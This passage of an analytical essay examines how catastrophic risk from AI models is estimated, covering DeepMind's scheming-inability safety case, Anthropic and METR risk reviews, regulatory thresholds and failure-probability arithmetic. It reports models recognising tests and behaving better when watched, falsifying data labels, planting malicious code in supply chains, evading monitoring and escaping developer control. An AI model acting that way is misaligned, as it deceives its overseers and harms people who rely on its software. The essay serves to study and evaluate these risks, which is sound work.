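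Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining this argument with Assurance 2.0 for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praise DeepMind for publishing its reasoning and being unusually explicit about it. They could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision.

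The reviewers' first difficulty was that DeepMind did not define severe harm. In another paper, the company describes it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to define it themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Without a definition, nobody can say which events would prove the claim wrong, so nobody can estimate their probability.

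DeepMind also left out the quantitative analysis that safety engineers would expect. It set no target for reducing the risk, did not rate how critical the system was, did not link its tests to required levels of statistical confidence, and gave no figure for the remaining risk. In the abstract of its paper, DeepMind described the model as "almost certainly" incapable of such harm, but in the diagram of the argument it wrote that the model "could not" cause it. The reviewers did not calculate a confidence figure for the argument themselves, because too many defeaters were unresolved for the result to be meaningful.

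The reviewers also challenged the idea that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, an error in new trading software cost the firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. The Knight Capital loss does not meet the reviewers' definition of severe harm, but the CrowdStrike case is a good counterexample because a single change that passed ordinary checks caused the damage without anyone hiding anything.

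The reviewers then tried to weigh DeepMind's test results formally, using a measure of how strongly evidence E supports a claim C:

support = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

A model that lacks the ability to act stealthily might have a 95% probability of failing a test of stealth, while a model that has the ability but deliberately underperforms might have a 50% probability. A failure would then multiply the odds that the model lacks the ability by 1.9. Five failures on independent tests would multiply the odds by about 25. But if a model that underperforms on one test does so on all of them, five failures are hardly better evidence than one. The answer therefore depends on a judgement about the model's hidden behaviour, which the tests were supposed to settle.

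The reviewers considered the probabilities too subjective, and the tests too closely related, to report numbers in their main text, so they used words such as "moderate" and "weak". The tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performs poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the same abilities in real use. The two people who weighed the evidence found that doing so made them examine it from different angles, but that the outputs were "not directly useful".

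DeepMind also expected its conclusion to cover the model's immediate successors for only about four months. The reviewers point out that the argument relies partly on the model lacking abilities, such as planning and awareness of context, that developers are working to improve because they make models more useful.

### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic publishes reports on catastrophic risk from its own models and states its conclusions in words. In February 2026, it rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In August, it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

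The ratings are based on several kinds of evidence. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) considered each route to catastrophe separately and stated how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals and the company's chances of detecting dangerous behaviour. The evidence was strong against plans that would require a model to act reliably and evade detection for a long time, and weaker against single harmful actions. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) adds evidence from experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates and tests for misalignment.

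The August report comes closer to a calculation. It covers eight routes to catastrophe, such as undermining safety research, planting weaknesses in code and escaping from the company's computers. For these routes, Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of misalignment that could arise naturally in training. It treats the risk from each kind as the product of the probability of the misalignment, the harm it would do if nobody intervened and the probability that the company fails to stop that harm.

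| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if unchecked | Chance of failing to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Low for likelihood and harm combined | | Low |

The factors are words, so readers have no agreed way to multiply them. One reader might take "very low" as 1% and "somewhat low" as 30%, which gives 0.3% for the second row before counting the size of the harm. Another, reading the table just as correctly, might choose 0.01% and 10%, which gives 0.001%, a figure 300 times smaller.

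The factors also share an assumption. Anthropic's central claim is that its models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining the company's oversight. Much of the rest of the argument depends on it, because Anthropic treats the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is little of it. Suppose two factors are each 1% if this claim is true and 50% if it is false, and there is a 5% chance that it is false. Each factor then averages 3.45%, and multiplying the averages gives about 0.12%. The correct result is

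0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.5² = 0.0126

or about 1.3%, more than ten times as much.

Anthropic's argument that it would stop most harm depends on four steps. A misaligned model would probably attempt harm several times, some of the attempts would happen where the company monitors its models, the monitoring would detect at least one, and staff would then fix the problem. If each step has a 90% probability given the steps before it, the probability that all four hold is 66%. The second step needs particular care because Anthropic has disclosed a case, highlighted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

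Small changes in wording can affect how much credit safeguards such as monitoring deserve. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system.

### METR's reviews

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of these reports with access to non-public material. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, found most of the evidence clearly presented but asked for more analysis in places. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low, and did not think the report adequately supported it.

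In October 2026, METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

These two judgements are compatible because they rest on different evidence. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. A model with dangerous goals may still pose little risk if it can't act on them. Ruling out such goals requires tests that would reveal them, and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher level of risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

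A made-up calculation shows why a clean result may add so little. An assessor is 90% sure that a model has no dangerous goals. The developer's checks would find nothing in 99% of safe models, but also in 70% of dangerous ones. After the checks find nothing, the assessor's confidence is

0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.93

so almost all of it was there before the checks. If they missed only 5% of dangerous models, the same result would raise it to 99.4%.

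METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic also weakens as models improve. If the risk is low because a model's abilities are limited, each more capable model needs a new argument. The August report already covered an internal model, "Model 2", that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, then the strongest model Anthropic had released.

### Legal requirements and company thresholds

Two sets of rules now require large developers to assess such risks, but neither sets a maximum probability. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits developers of the most advanced models to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control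 over a model). The estimate can be quantitative, such as a range of percentages with a range of damages in euros, or qualitative, such as a rating of "moderate".

Signatories must also define risk tiers and explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, though signatories may add risk estimates to the definitions. They must also allow a safety margin, but the Code does not specify its size.

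California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines the harm more precisely. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Such incidents include help with weapons of mass destruction and a model escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law does not define how probable a "material" risk is.

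The companies' own frameworks mostly use capability thresholds too, with different ideas of what counts as severe.

| Document | Size of harm | What the threshold measures | Maximum probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No fixed number | Mainly capabilities, in tiers that the company defines | None |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Capabilities, as the company defines them | None |
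| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Capabilities, rated "High" or "Critical" | None |
| DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | "Severe harm", with no number | "Critical capability levels", with earlier alert thresholds | None |

An attack that killed 200 people would count as catastrophic under SB 53 but not as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. Two companies could therefore both describe a risk as low while referring to events of very different sizes.

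Capability thresholds are popular because a developer can test whether a model completes a task much more easily than it can estimate how often someone will use the model to cause a disaster. But a developer can infer little about the size of the risk from a crossed threshold. To estimate a probability from a capability, it also needs the other factors in SaferAI's models, such as the number of attackers and their attempts.

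Even capability thresholds can depend on forecasts. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is twice the rate of progress before AI assistance. The company concluded in August that it had not reached this threshold, but announced in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had. It based the new conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

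Aviation regulators specify both the harm and how rare it has to be, down to one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. SB 53 specifies the harm but not how rare it has to be. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that is hard to enforce when a developer describes the risk with a word like "low". If a catastrophe happened a year later, the developer could still argue that the risk had been low and the catastrophe was bad luck.

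## When no method supplies a defensible number

A developer who calls a risk "low" may be unable to give a more exact estimate. Testing, reweighting, simulation and extrapolation all depend on knowing how often each kind of input will occur. Priors and expert estimates require some experience with similar cases, and a target only sets how rare a failure has to be. For some systems and hazards, developers have neither the input frequencies nor the relevant experience.

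### Inputs that someone chooses

An attacker can change the failure probability by changing how often each kind of input occurs. If someone finds a sticker that makes the camera network miss a stop sign and puts it on every sign in the southern city, the miss rate there rises from one in a thousand to nearly 100%, even though the network hasn't changed.

AI agents that read web pages are exposed to prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a page to redirect the agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, gives the model a 99.79% success rate at resisting them. If each attempt independently has a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 330 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. After one success, the attacker can reuse the same text, and the 0.21% no longer applies. OpenAI accounts for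 repeated attempts in another test, which the model passes only if it withstands all of them. But nobody knows how many attempts real attackers will make, or how closely those attackers will resemble the ones in the test.

Inputs can also change without an attacker. The University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020) describes automated driving as an "open context", because nobody can fully specify the environment when designing the car. Strigini notes that his statistical methods assume an unchanging world, whereas the growing number of automated cars will change traffic. Language models acquire new uses even faster. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and within four weeks added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. A rate of harmful answers measured in ordinary chats would be weak evidence about such agents.

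If the change is slow, the developer can keep measuring the new mix of inputs and update the figure. Attackers are harder to keep up with because they respond to each fix.

### Models that recognise tests

Test results are useful only if the system behaves the same way in use as it does in testing. Unlike the stop-sign network, which can't distinguish a test from a real road, a frontier model can often detect that it is being tested and may then act differently.

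In 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release. The model's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. In one simulated task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate about 200 times lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not consider such low rates substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra recognised tests so often and the testing period was short.

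A simple calculation supports Apollo's caution. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the 10,000 runs, all 17 falsifications come from the other 5,000, and the rate in real use would be 0.34%, twice the measured rate. If it recognises 99% of the runs, the 17 come from the remaining 100, and the rate in real use would be 17%. To correct the measured rate, the developer would have to know how often the model recognises a test without mentioning it. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of being tested in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of tests, or its awareness might only be less visible.

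A failure rate measured in tests can be lower or higher than the rate in real use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a quick and "very tentative" experiment in which one added line told the model that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, and a wrong description moved them in the opposite direction from a correct one. A developer therefore can't treat a failure rate from such tests as a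 cautious upper bound.

Developers could publish how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, but they don't always do so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked this awareness to a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, but offered little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behaviour. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the US level within a few months.

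More realistic tests help. OpenAI had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 past internal coding tasks in a simulation. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short. Monitoring real use avoids the difference between test and use, but provides results only after people have started using the model.

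### Unlisted hazards and events without precedent

Nobody can estimate the probability of a hazard that no one has thought of. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a test for supply-chain attacks after models had carried them out against real open-source projects. In these attacks, a model plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. In the institute's simulation, Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A perfect score on tests that left out this hazard would have been no evidence about it, and the institute warns that its own tests cover only a small range of behaviour.

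Random testing in real use is a partial remedy, because it counts any failure that someone recognises, whether or not it was on a list. It still misses hazards too rare to occur during the test. Developers also have to decide which harms count. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* says it is unclear which hazardous events a safety case for frontier AI should cover. In one of its examples, a model with a wrongly specified goal might count as a hazard from the start or only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage.

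Other hazards are familiar but have never occurred. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that nobody has observed such an event and no field has a record of predicting one, whereas during the Covid pandemic epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) also criticizes made-up figures for the "probability of doom". Their criticism also applies to expert panels' catastrophe forecasts, although those forecasters at least have track records on ordinary questions.

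An event that has never happened can still be given a defensible probability if the mechanism behind it is simple and well understood. A lottery operator, for example, knows how likely a particular ticket is to win without ever having seen it win. No one has a comparably good theory of how advanced AI systems will behave.

### The chance that the derivation is wrong

Even a fully documented number holds only if its derivation is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this argument about disasters that could kill billions of people. Like Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation for safety cases, theirs adds the risk that remains if the argument is flawed:

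P(event) = P(sound) × P(event, if sound) + P(flawed) × P(event, if flawed)

Suppose an argument yields 10⁻⁹ and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the event has a probability of 10⁻³ if it is. Then

0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

This is a thousand times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term.

Modest claims are much less sensitive to the chance that the tests behind them were flawed. If the network's miss rate in tests is 1 in 1,000, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the tests were flawed and the true rate is 10%, the overall probability of a miss rises only to about 1.1 in 1,000.

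A flaw could also mean that the event is less likely than stated, but Ord and colleagues argue that when the stated probability is close to zero, almost any other value would be higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies their argument to courts, cites an extreme example, a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No one can be sure enough of a chain of reasoning to support such a figure. The written safety analysis of particle collisions that Mangano had co-authored gave no probability.

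### Guesses on both sides

The total depends almost entirely on the two added figures. A reader could object that these are guesses, so 10⁻⁶ is no better founded than 10⁻⁹.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Total if a flaw means 10⁻¹ | Total if a flaw means 10⁻³ | Total if a flaw means 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

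Nobody should enter 10⁻⁶ in a safety case as an estimate. But an analyst who states 10⁻⁹ as the overall probability is also guessing, because that figure assumes the second term is practically zero.

Some evidence exists on how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite dosing errors in 1% to 2% of hospital drug administrations, and a statistical model in which 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Safety analyses of learned components contain errors too. Pai, for example, corrected one that used the wrong distribution. Many such errors are harmless, and rates from medicine may not carry over to engineering, but a 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument is flawed doesn't look pessimistic.

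The probability of the event if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. Two of Ord and colleagues' examples show that a flaw does not always hide a danger. In 1954, the designers of the American nuclear test Castle Bravo overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a fisherman. A collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory ran for five years on a flawed safety argument, which relied on the Earth's survival so far even though no one would be alive to observe the alternative. When Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this, the upper bound on the risk fell from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² per year.

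Ord and colleagues avoid the difficulty by working backwards from an acceptable risk. If the limit is 10⁻⁹ and the analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the event's probability given a flaw would have to be below about 10⁻⁶. The developer would have to defend that figure separately.

Operating experience, which new systems lack, can limit how much a flawed analysis matters. For the airplane fleet that flew 90 million hours without a particular failure, the upper bound of 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour holds even if the analysis was wrong. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the analysis then adds only about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour to the failure probability.

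A second argument for the same conclusion also lowers the total. If each argument has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the total in the worked case drops to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. But arguments can share flaws, just as redundant sensor channels can share errors. If a tenth of the flaws affect both arguments, the total is about 10⁻⁷.

Ord and colleagues also apply this reasoning to their own paper. Even with a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the stated 10⁻⁹ should stand, the remaining 10% would raise the estimate to about 10⁻⁷.

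### Tracing a claimed number

Readers of a safety case can find out a good deal about a number without special expertise, by asking five questions:

1. What counts as a failure, and what does the unit measure?
2. Where did the number first appear, and did someone measure it, calculate it, estimate it or set it as a target?
3. If someone calculated it, where did each input come from?
4. How much data would it take to demonstrate the number directly, and how much is there?
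5. What is left after removing every assumption that nobody has checked?

An invented example is the claim "the detector fails once in 10⁸ hours", made about an obstacle detector that combines a camera with radar. "Fails" means that both miss the same obstacle, and the hours are those in which the system was switched on. The number first appeared in a design report, whose writers had multiplied two rates of one failure in 10⁴ hours. The camera's rate came from a test of 30,000 hours without a miss, which gives an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ per hour by the rule of three. The radar's rate was a target in the supplier's specification, and someone had read compliance with the specification as a measured rate.

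Demonstrating the claim directly would take 300 million hours without a failure, 10,000 times as many as the company has. The design report instead relied on the radar's target failure rate and the assumption that the two sensors fail independently, but no evidence supports either.

The camera test still supports a bound on the detector's failure rate, because the detector can't fail unless the camera does. But the car was parked for 18,000 of the 30,000 hours. The other 12,000 hours support a claim of at most one failure in 4,000 hours of driving, at 95% confidence and only for conditions like those in the test. This bound is 25,000 times weaker than the original claim. The detector may fail far less often, but the company has no evidence that it does.

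### Acting without a number

Strigini considers some safety requirements "inevitably quantitative". If a government allows automated cars in order to improve road safety, someone has to check whether the cars do improve it. Good design and careful verification are necessary, but they can't show this. He adds that using formal statistics exposes fallacies and makes people state and defend their assumptions, which is especially useful when data are scarce. But he accepts that nobody can guarantee a death rate of 10⁻⁸ per mile over the whole life of a car model, and proposes extending operation step by step instead.

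*Clear, Compelling Arguments* argues for a rigorous process. Aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and testing is only one step. This argument is strongest for hazards that nobody can quantify. For example, a developer that removes material about weapons from a model's training data may reduce a risk of unknown size. The paper recommends the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a developer stop when the cost of reducing a risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The principle doesn't require a maximum probability, but the developer still needs a rough idea of the risk to judge the benefit. If a catastrophe seems infinitely severe, a case the paper also discusses, no cost of reducing the risk would be disproportionate.

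A safety case can draw on both process and numbers. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW combined qualitative and quantitative methods for its first system that drives without constant supervision, which regulators approved. Koopman and Widen argue that an automated car has to meet several criteria at once, including not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. A fleet that cut total deaths from 100 to 50 would fail that criterion if pedestrian deaths rose from 20 to 40.

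A bound is often enough for a decision. In the invented example, the evidence supports an upper bound of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. If the detector only assists a human driver and the company can accept 10⁻³, it can go ahead. If the detector must work alone and the limit is 10⁻⁷, the company knows it needs more evidence. A range also shows the uncertainty, though people may remember only its favourable end.

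Words such as "low" avoid claiming more precision than the evidence allows. Gold argues that people take a specialist's percentage as an expert estimate even when no data supports it, and that specialists can warn of a danger without giving one. But a single word can confuse the size of a risk with uncertainty about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the August change in its misalignment rating to increased uncertainty. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". Readers can't tell from that word whether the company's best estimate rose or only its uncertainty did, whereas a range would show the difference.

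Refusing to deploy is the most cautious option. Ord and colleagues point out that people can avoid any danger from a particle collider by not turning it on. For the Large Hadron Collider, they assumed an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety report was flawed. To stay within that limit, the chance of disaster if the report was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument for such a low value. Refusal puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, which is reasonable when everyone else would share the harm.

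Waiting can also lead to more deaths. Strigini cites an estimate by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that introducing automated cars soon that prevent 10% of road deaths would save more people over 30 years than waiting for cars that prevent 90%. A ban on everything that might conceivably cause a catastrophe would also forbid dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism, dropping the pencil is no more likely to end the world than not dropping it.

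The case for refusal is therefore strongest when a catastrophe is plausible and couldn't be stopped once it began. A company can start with a few robotaxis and withdraw them if the first month goes badly, but it can't withdraw a model that has copied itself to computers outside the company's control.
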